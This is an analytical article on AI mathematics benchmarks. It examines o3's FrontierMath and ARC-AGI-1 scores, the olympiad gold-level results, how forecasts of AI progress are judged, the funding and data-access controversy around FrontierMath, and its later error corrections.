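# AI results in advanced mathematics that came earlier than experts and developers expected

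## The three tests, and what makes a result early

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had managed about 2%. It also reported that o3 had scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which its earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. This was enough for a gold-level score, one at or above that year's cutoff for a human gold medal. Many mathematicians, forecasters and AI researchers had expected such results later, in some cases years later.

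### The models

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage plausibly, one short piece of text (a token) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. o3 and both olympiad models are reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that reasoning systems improved most in mathematics, coding and science. It also finds that earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger, while recent gains came increasingly from extra training after the main run and extra computation during use.

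That second source of gains is test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A developer can increase it through longer chains of steps, more search among candidate solutions, or repeated refinement of a draft. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, this can solve problems that larger models cannot. Anyone who in early 2024 projected mathematical ability from the size of the next model left out this source of gains.

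o3 itself is a good illustration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by the organisation that runs the puzzle test, gives 75.7% for a configuration that sampled six attempts per task and 87.5% for one that sampled 1,024, at roughly 172 times the computation. So "o3's score" is not a single number. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, draw the general conclusion that for methods of this type a score belongs to an approach together with its compute budget, and never to the approach alone.

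A model's answers vary from run to run, so it also matters how many answers count. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved when one answer per problem counts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take a model that gets a problem right in 3 tries out of 10. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Nothing about the model has changed between those two figures. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training methods, warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to stumble on a correct solution. (Sampling many attempts is a different matter from handing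 in many answers. A system can generate a thousand attempts internally and still submit one.)

The last term, formal proof, means a proof written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it line by line. An ordinary proof, written in prose and symbols, needs a competent human reader. Google DeepMind's 2024 olympiad systems wrote formal proofs, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language for them. Its 2025 model wrote proofs in prose directly from the official problem texts, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

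### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath from original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. About 25% of these problems are in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3, so a model could in principle score about 25% by solving all of Tier 1 and nothing else. Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics, came later, in July 2025, and was not part of the o3 announcement.

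The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a program marks it 1 or 0. The program checks only the answer, so a model can get the point by guessing the right number from a pattern, or lose it through a slip in the last line of a good argument. In Epoch AI's own test runs, the model can also write and run code while it works. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) points out that the scores therefore reflect mathematics done with computational tools rather than pen-and-paper reasoning.

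Most of the problems are private to keep them out of training data, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. The 2024 and 2025 scores come from the uncorrected set, in which a correct answer received no credit if the stored answer was wrong. Those scores therefore contain this error as well as the usual noise.

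### ARC-AGI-1

This one is not a mathematics test. It belongs here because OpenAI announced o3's score on it alongside the FrontierMath score.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the puzzles in 2019. Each task shows usually about three pairs of grids, in which some rule turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The grids measure at most 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the whole output, and gets two attempts. The full set has 1,000 tasks: 400 public ones for training, 400 public ones for evaluation, and two hidden sets of 100. ARC Prize uses one of the hidden sets, called "semi-private", to test commercial models. It has to send those tasks to the companies' servers, so there is some risk that they will leak.

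The puzzles require only notions such as what an object is, elementary arithmetic and basic topology, with no specialist knowledge or language. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. They also cite a study in which, for 99% of the public evaluation tasks, at least one of ten online workers found the solution. That second figure resembles a model's pass@10 score and doesn't measure how well an average person would do.

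FrontierMath is hard for nearly everyone, so an unexpectedly high score suggests expertise that people had thought would take longer to reach. ARC-AGI-1 is easy for people but was very hard for machines for years, so an unexpectedly high score there suggests a basic ability that many had thought language models lacked.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

More than 100 countries send teams of up to six students, who compete individually. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours without books or calculators. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and human markers read every script.

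Olympiad graders mark the proof. In a preview published before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI notes that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven. The same answer would get full credit on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also explains that proofs had been a weak spot for language models because the reinforcement learning that made the models good at mathematics (training that rewards successful outputs) relied heavily on problems with short answers. A good FrontierMath score therefore didn't guarantee a good olympiad score.

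The rules allow medals for about half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The target for gold is therefore about one contestant in twelve, or 8%, but the actual share varies. IMO's *Results* show 72 golds among 630 contestants in 2025, or 11.4%.

The cutoff varies much more. It was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the highest since 2005. A system with four complete solutions and no other points would score 28, which was enough for gold in 2017 and 2021 but would have missed it in 2025 by seven points, the value of one problem. A gold medal therefore reflects rank among that year's students, not a fixed level of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the two companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold.

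### What "early" means

A result is early only compared with a forecast that has a date and names an event. A general sense that olympiad problems are very hard doesn't count, because no outcome could contradict it.

Judging whether a result came early requires defining the event as carefully as the date. Epoch AI's preview gave AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs, a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released a result for it. Google DeepMind did get a gold-level score that July, but with a Gemini language model that wrote in prose. That score doesn't count for or against the forecast as written, though it would have fulfilled a looser one, "Google gets gold". Careful forecasting questions therefore include resolution criteria, written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. These specify the kind of system, the time allowed, who does the marking,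 and whether the model has to be public.

Forecasts of AI in mathematics come in roughly three forms, and they don't support the same conclusions.

Some people give a median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If the median is 2030 and the event happens in 2025, the five-year gap is a natural measure of earliness, but not of error, since half of all events should happen before a good forecaster's median. Measuring error also requires knowing the spread of the forecast. Five years early is a mild surprise for someone who gave the event a 20% chance of happening by 2025, but a bad miss for someone who gave it 1%.

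A probability by a deadline ("25% by the end of next year"), by contrast, directly measures how surprised the forecaster should be if the event happens in time, but it doesn't give the date they expected. Converting between the two requires an assumption about how the chance changes over time. If the event has a 25% chance of happening each year until it does, the cumulative probability is 44% after two years and 58% after three, so the median falls in the third year. If the forecaster thinks the event will happen either soon or not for decades, the same 25% goes with a median far in the future.

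The third form is a phrase, such as "several years". It has no probability attached, so we can't tell how confident the speaker was or calculate how wrong the forecast was. The event is often vague too. If someone expects a benchmark to hold out for several years and a model then scores 25% on it, it is unclear whether the benchmark has held out. At most, we can say that an event arriving within months contradicts "several years" on any ordinary reading, provided everyone agrees that it was the event the speaker meant.

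For all three tests, it also matters when the person spoke. A forecast from 2021 rests on very different evidence from one made the week before the contest, so the later one should be more accurate.

### Surprise in bits, and the limits of a single outcome

For forecasts with a probability attached, there is a standard way to put a number on surprise:

surprise in bits = log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Suppose someone gives an event a 25% chance and it happens. The surprise is log₂(4), or 2 bits, the same as for two heads in a row from a fair coin. If the event had not happened, the surprise would have been log₂(1/0.75), about 0.4 bits. A 50% forecast of something that happens costs 1 bit, a 5% forecast 4.3 bits and a 1% forecast 6.6.

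A large number of bits for a single event doesn't prove that the forecaster was bad. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, the events they give a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 25% to each of 20 unrelated events. About five of them will happen, and each of those five, looked at alone, will seem like a mistake. If ten of the 20 happened, that would be real evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster would see ten or more only about 1.4% of the time.

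A single outcome can still shift confidence between rival forecasters. If one person gave an event 25% and another gave it 75%, its happening should triple the odds in favour of the second person's view. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 50%, the odds should rise by a factor of 500. That is strong evidence about who understood this question better, though it doesn't settle how well calibrated either person is in general.

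Pooling the FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-1 and olympiad results provides less evidence than three independent results would, because all three came from reasoning models within seven months. A forecaster who failed to foresee that one advance would probably miss on all three, so the three misses are closer to one miss than to three. Early results also attract more attention than predicted breakthroughs that never arrive. A sample of results chosen because they were early will make almost any forecaster look too cautious.

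The people whose expectations are on record fall into three groups with different information. Benchmark authors and mathematicians know how hard the problems are for humans, which may not reflect how hard they are for machines, and they tend to describe their expectations in words rather than give dates or probabilities. Outside forecasters are the main source of dates and probabilities, through tournaments, surveys, prediction platforms and public bets, but they see only what the companies publish. Developers also see unreleased models, so their surprise is stronger evidence that a result came early, although they have commercial reasons to sound confident in public.

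## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath: the announced score and the later checks

OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, on a model that nobody outside the company could use. It announced the result on the last of twelve days of product announcements, in a half-hour video titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison's *Live blog* (2024) of the video notes that early access would go to researchers who wanted to help with safety testing. ARC Prize had checked the puzzle score that OpenAI announced in the same video, but nobody had checked the 25.2% FrontierMath score. Epoch AI had no part in the run, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

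*o3, Oh My*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints comparison figures from posts by Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI. Earlier models such as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, scored about 2% at pass@1 and about 6% at pass@8. o3's score was about twelve times the first figure and four times the second. The pass@8 figure overstates the older models' ability, because the marker, not the model, picks the right answer out of the eight. The comparison with the pass@1 figure probably overstates o3's advantage, because OpenAI seems to have used far more computation per problem than Epoch AI had.

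How much more is unclear. In the video, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said only that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, BusinessGhana's reprint of a report by the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI's chart had a dark bar for o3 with a lighter one above it, and outsiders had to guess what the shades meant. One commentator, in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, took the dark bar to mean six tries per problem and the light one to mean the best of 1,000, but offered this only as his understanding. Those numbers resemble the settings that ARC Prize reported for the puzzles. "Best of 1,000" would also be an odd description of a pass@1 score, unless the system itself picked which answer to submit, for instance the most common one.

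Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the problem set was the version of 26 November 2024, which Epoch AI says had 180 problems. The score of 25.2% would be 45.4 of those problems, which isn't a whole number, so OpenAI presumably averaged over several runs or left a few problems out.

### What a score of 25% can consist of

With the tiers' shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, the overall score is

S = 0.25·t₁ + 0.5·t₂ + 0.25·t₃,

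where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the shares solved in each tier. Very different kinds of mathematician can produce the same S. Suppose the 180 problems followed these shares exactly, with 45 in Tier 1, 90 in Tier 2 and 45 in Tier 3. Each row below then adds up to 45 solved problems, or 25%.

| Hypothetical system | Tier 1 (of 45) | Tier 2 (of 90) | Tier 3 (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at contest problems, weak beyond them | 36 (80%) | 8 (9%) | 1 (2%) |
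| Declines steadily with difficulty | 27 (60%) | 16 (18%) | 2 (4%) |
| Equally good at every tier | 11 (24%) | 23 (26%) | 11 (24%) |

In the top row, four-fifths of the points come from problems that Besiroglu compared to the olympiad and to the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. A system with that mix would be impressive, but its 25% would be almost no evidence of research ability. The announcement gave only the total, so outsiders could not tell which row was closest to o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the next day that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers but probably still struggled with the hardest of Tier 3. His statement rules out a score made up entirely of Tier 1 problems, but little else.

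The best hint about how o3 performed on each tier comes from o3-mini, a smaller related model that OpenAI released early in 2025, but the results are mixed. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, on its high setting and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt and over 28% of Tier 3. If those figures are right, it solved about 33% of Tiers 1 and 2 combined, so it did nearly as well on the hardest tier as on the others. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini, on its medium setting, found a much higher solve rate in Tier 1 than in Tiers 2 and 3.

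Matolcsi (2025), a former olympiad silver medallist whom the December announcement had badly frightened, quotes both findings in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI's finding leads him to ask whether a model that solves about the same share of olympiad-level and research-level problems is as good as a bright schoolchild or as good as a researcher. He guesses that it is neither, and that the model solves the problems in each tier that need knowledge and calculation but no real insight. On that view, a tier describes how much a human has to know before starting, and a Tier 3 problem can be easy for a system that already has that knowledge.

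His own trials supported this. As far as he could tell, o3-mini couldn't solve a single recent olympiad problem, and on proof-based contests it did worse than he had in ninth grade. One problem, from a Hungarian school competition, asked whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each exactly once and its jump lengths also include each exactly once. The model got even the final answer wrong each time he tried, though four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved the problem. Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, had told him in December that he expected o3 to win olympiad gold easily because of its 25% score, so the results surprised Glazer too.

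Matolcsi used the ordinary chat interface. Glazer reasonably replied that OpenAI had got its results with drastically longer reasoning than the public could buy, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Matolcsi accepted this as an interesting correction but kept most of his argument. I think he was right to keep the part about format, because it applies however long the model runs. A model can reach a short, checkable answer through calculation and a good guess, and it's hard to write a problem that prevents this.

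Even so, 25% is not a low score by human standards. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition among eight teams and puts human performance at roughly 20–30%, or about 35% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it. The competition used a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark, so these figures can't be compared directly with scores on it. They do suggest that solving a quarter of the problems was beyond most individual mathematicians, mainly because no one person knows all the fields.

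### Who had seen the problems

A month after the o3 announcement, the debate shifted from what the score meant to whether OpenAI had taken a fair test. *FrontierMath* (Glazer et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, was published in early November and did not mention OpenAI. Neither did the next three versions, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The fifth version, published on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

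Some of the people who had written the problems were the most upset. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them on shared editing sites, to keep them secret. Many had concluded that no AI company would see the problems. The post's author believed that some contributors were named on the paper and still didn't know who had paid for it.

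Besiroglu replied on the forum that Epoch AI had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said there was a verbal agreement that it wouldn't train models on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but couldn't share questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI had asked to disclose the partnership before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was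 paying, and that it had not done so systematically.

Accounts of the held-out problems conflict. Besiroglu's reply mentioned a set that OpenAI hadn't seen and that allowed independent checks, which seems to imply that the set already existed. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25% claim. According to the official clarification, which supports Glazer's account, Epoch AI was "finalizing" 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. So in December there was no finished held-out set for testing o3. McAleese had called the problems "held-out" when he announced the score, but this was true only in the sense that OpenAI said it had not trained on them.

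OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could have inflated the score in two ways. OpenAI could have trained on the solutions, or it could have tested many candidate models on the problems during development and kept whatever raised the score. Several commenters on the post worried more about the second method, which would tune the final model to the benchmark without putting any of its problems in the training data, so a promise not to train on them wouldn't rule it out. OpenAI publicly denied doing either. It said that it hadn't trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and hadn't used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

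We have only OpenAI's word for that, but the circumstances mostly support it. The paper came out six weeks before the announcement, which left little time to steer a large training run. A model that had memorised the solutions should also have scored well above 25%. Glazer personally thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

A later result bears on the worry that OpenAI tuned its models to the FrontierMath problems it owned. For Tier 4, the harder set added in 2025, OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back another 20. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 in January 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there was no evidence of over-fitting. This doesn't prove that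 access gives no advantage, because the held-out problems may have been easier, and the test involved a different model a year later. Still, if OpenAI routinely tuned its models to the problems it owned, one would expect the model to have done better on those than on the held-out ones.

### The test of the released model

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results on 18 April and found a score of about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025).

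Chance can't explain the drop from 25% to 10%. The 25% score, on 180 problems, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and Epoch AI's 10%, on 290 problems, has one of about 2. The 15-point gap is about four times the standard error of the difference. The model, the computation and the problems had all changed between the two tests.

ARC Prize says OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for cost, speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology, a technology news site. The same report says that two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini on its high setting, did better than o3 in Epoch AI's test. However, Epoch AI's figure for o3-mini was 11%, only one point above o3's, and that difference is well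 within the noise.

The problems had changed too, since Epoch AI had replaced the November set of 180 with a larger one. That probably accounts for only part of the drop. Suppose the 290 problems included the earlier 180. The 45 that o3 solved in December would make up 15.5% of the new set even if it had failed on every one of the 110 additions. (Epoch AI's name for the 290 includes the word "private", which has misled people. It means that Epoch AI hasn't published them. It doesn't mean that OpenAI hasn't seen them.)

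The remaining explanations are computation and the software around the model, and o3-mini is the more useful comparison for these. OpenAI reported 32% for it and Epoch AI 11%, though the model's name and setting were the same. Glazer wrote that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores meant. They might reflect extreme amounts of computation, tools, extra software or a majority vote among many answers, and he was fairly sure that no member of the public could get such performance out of the model. Epoch AI's limit on tokens also mattered. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because newer models kept reaching the old one. The April test therefore seems to have allowed about 100,000.

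According to BusinessGhana's reprint, OpenAI's December chart already included a score close to the 10% that Epoch AI reported in April. This was the lower of the chart's two scores, shown as a dark bar. Nearly all the headlines between December and April used the higher score, 25%, shown as a light bar.

The December result was still surprising, but narrower than it first looked. OpenAI had an in-house system that could answer about a quarter of these problems when it used a lot of computing power on each, and nobody has produced good evidence against that. It had no product that could do the same, though the announcement let many people think one was a few weeks away. The product it released scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, which was also a large jump from the older models' 2%.

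This affects how early the result came. Besiroglu said the 25.2% score was about a year ahead of his median forecast. The lead is smaller if the result is dated from when Epoch AI first measured at least 25% on a publicly available model. That happened after the April test and no later than January 2026, when Epoch AI listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1 to 3.

### Tier 4 and the corrected problems

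Epoch AI announced Tier 4 on 21 December 2024, the day after the o3 video, because the existing tiers no longer looked hard enough. Glazer planned for teams of one to three mathematicians to spend six weeks on each problem. To speed things up, Epoch AI also invited mathematicians to a symposium, paid them $1,500 each, and had them try out draft problems on current models. According to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), each problem needed a checkable answer, a negligible chance of a lucky guess, and a solution whose computations ran in under an hour.

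The participants found the guessing rule hard to satisfy. When a model got a draft problem right, its written steps sometimes showed it had solved a much simpler related problem with the same answer. Asok remarks that an examiner would fail a student for that. Many participants said that even a model that solved their finished problems wouldn't have understood anything. The same complaint came up after the launch, when Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, judged the models' solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems valid but noted that both took numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

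Scores on Tier 4 started about as low as scores on the first three tiers had been before o3. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, it solved one of the 48 problems, though connection errors affected eight others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro had solved six (13%) by the autumn. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro held the record with 15 (31%), and all models together had solved 17.

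A large part of the benchmark later turned out to be faulty, and there had been earlier signs of this. In early 2025 Matolcsi noticed within five minutes that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. As far as he knew, nobody had reported the error in the four months the problem had been online. The problem's author then fixed it. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems on which GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit but hadn't. It also found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as worded, but the stored answer was for the problem the author had meant to write.

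On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The human check that followed found more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final count on 12 June was 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, errors affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The share was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%).

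The main effect of these errors was to make the older scores too low. If a correct solver could never have received credit on any of the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the highest possible honest score was 57%, and o3's 25.2% would amount to 44% of the sound problems. Its true score is probably between 25.2% and 44%, because a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded question was meant to ask. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about AI, reports that all scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead, though some of that increase must come from the repairs.

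Given the errors in FrontierMath, o3 can only have been better at sound problems than its score suggested, so the December result is no less surprising. The errors also affect predictions of when a model would reach, for example, 80% on the benchmark, because models might never have reached that score on the original set, however good they became.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls it saturation. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, and 40 of the other 41 rounds to 97.6%, so Astra apparently missed one. Prior access can't explain this score, because Epoch AI had held back the solutions to 20 Tier 4 problems. Even if all seven deleted problems came from that group, 13 would remain, and Astra could have missed at most one of them.

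Astra's margin over its rivals was less steady. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* and found that the Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day, while Astra's did not change. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said that its changes were corrections and that such results vary by a few points with the exact model version, software and run.

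The rise from 5% to 97.6% took 14 months. The problem set changed during that time, but the repairs account for little of the rise. If the best model of July 2025 solved two or three problems, all among the 31 sound ones, it would have scored at most 10% on those. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

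## o3 on ARC-AGI: a score checked by the benchmark's organisers

OpenAI graded its own FrontierMath run, but ARC Prize tested o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so there is little doubt that the model got the ARC-AGI-1 scores OpenAI announced. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because it depends on what o3 was trained on, how much computation it used, and which earlier systems it is compared with.

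### What a puzzle looks like

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks involve a single rule. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as a typical one. The task below is an invented example of that rule, with smaller grids than most real tasks. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the empty background.

```
          Pair 1       Pair 2       Pair 3       Test

Input     0 1 1 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 5 5      7 7 7 0
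          0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      2 2 0 0      0 0 0 6      8 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 9

Output    0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      ?
          0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0      0 0 5 5
          0 1 1 0      2 2 0 0      0 0 0 6
```

Pair 1 fits at least three rules: the bar moves down three rows, the whole grid flips top to bottom, or the bar falls until it reaches the edge. Pair 2 rules out the first two, because the shape moves only one row and stays the right way up. Neither pair shows whether an object falls in one piece or cell by cell. In Pair 3 the bar of 5s comes to rest on the 6 with nothing under its left half, so objects fall in one piece. In the test grid, the 8 drops one row, the 9 stays where it is, and the bar of 7s lands on the 8. The bottom two rows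 of the answer are 7 7 7 0 and 8 0 0 9.

o3 received the grids as text, whereas people see them as pictures. Its one-line instruction, which thezvi reprints from Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, was "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid."

### Two settings and a changing price

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, running each set at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose.

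| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

A sample here is a separate run at the same puzzle. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that, as she understood it, the system submitted the answer that came up most often. On the semi-private set, each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra computation went into more samples rather than longer chains of reasoning.

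Voting over more samples helps when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose the model solves a puzzle in 30% of its samples and never gives the same wrong answer twice. With six samples, the right answer has a 58% chance of appearing at least twice, which is enough to win the vote. With 1,024 samples, it wins practically every time. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win.

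Entries on ARC Prize's public leaderboard could spend at most $10,000. Whether o3 stayed within that limit depended on a price that had not yet been set. ARC Prize first estimated that the six-sample run on the 400 public tasks cost $6,677, and Mitchell gave $20 per task for the semi-private set, or about $2,000 in all. In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated the costs using the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. ARC Prize's co-founder, Mike Knoop, thought this was a closer match because of the amount of computation involved, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The estimate rose to $200 per task, or $20,000 for the semi-private set, twice the limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a later model, o3-pro, which gave about $27 per task for the six-sample run and $4,560 for the larger one,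 compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

The 87.5% score also passed the 85% threshold for ARC Prize's $600,000 grand prize, but o3 was never eligible. An entry had to solve the fully private set within 12 hours on a single graphics processor without an internet connection, which came to about $10 of computing. Entrants also had to publish their code.

### Which earlier systems to compare

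ARC Prize compared o3's score with 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Both figures are correct, but they come from giving a language model the puzzle and taking its first answer. Other researchers had spent years building systems for these puzzles, and by late 2024 the best of those systems solved more than half the puzzles.

One such system used GPT-4o itself. In June 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. His system ran every program on the example inputs and compared the results with the example outputs. It then sent the most promising failed programs back to GPT-4o for repair, and used the programs that fitted best to produce the answer. Chollet and colleagues report a score of 43% for this system on the semi-private set.

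The other main method was test-time training, in which a system retrains a small language model on each new puzzle's example pairs before answering, producing a slightly different model for every puzzle. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, used this method.

These are the scores on the semi-private set, with o3's lead over each in percentage points:

| System | Score | o3's lead, 6 samples | o3's lead, 1,024 samples |
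|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 5% | 70.7 | 82.5 |
| o1-preview, asked directly | 18% | 57.7 | 69.5 |
| Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o | 43% | 32.7 | 44.5 |
| Jeremy Berman's entry | 53.6% | 22.1 | 33.9 |
| The ARChitects | 56% | 19.7 | 31.5 |

Even the smallest lead in the table is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But that lead is less than a third of the lead over GPT-4o.

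Scores also depend on the test set, because the public evaluation tasks have generally proved easier than the hidden ones. A team at MIT led by Ekin Akyürek scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. With six samples, o3 led that team by 20 points on the public set and 28 on the semi-private set. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of contest entries could reach 81% on the fully private set, on which o3 was never tested. That is higher than o3's six-sample score on the semi-private set, though the tasks are different. If ARC Prize counted a task as solved when any entry solved it, as it had for an earlier contest, a single program combining the entries would have had to pick a correct entry for each of those tasks to score 81%.

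The specialised systems had also improved quickly in 2024. The best score on the private set had risen only from 20% in 2020 to 33% at the end of 2023. It then rose by about 22 points, to 55.5%, during the five-month contest that ended in November 2024. Six weeks after the contest closed, o3 using six samples beat the ARChitects by slightly less than that gain.

ARC Prize argued that nobody could have got o3's results by using more computation with GPT-4. That seems right for GPT-4 answering directly, but ARC Prize's report on the 2024 contest estimates that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. Solving 100 puzzles would then cost several million dollars. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond the method's results. If it is roughly right, though, a model from the spring of 2024 could have achieved a similar score with a large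 enough budget.

The right baseline for o3 depends on the forecast. For a forecast of when any program would pass 85%, the baseline is the specialised systems, and o3 continued a rise that was already under way. If the prediction was that general-purpose language models would keep failing these puzzles, the baseline is GPT-4o or o1-preview. On that question o3 was a sharp break, since it worked from a single plain instruction and didn't need a program built for grid puzzles.

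### The training-set objection

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which is about 300 puzzles with their answers. None of these was in the test, but many people who watched the announcement hadn't realised that OpenAI had trained o3 on any ARC puzzles.

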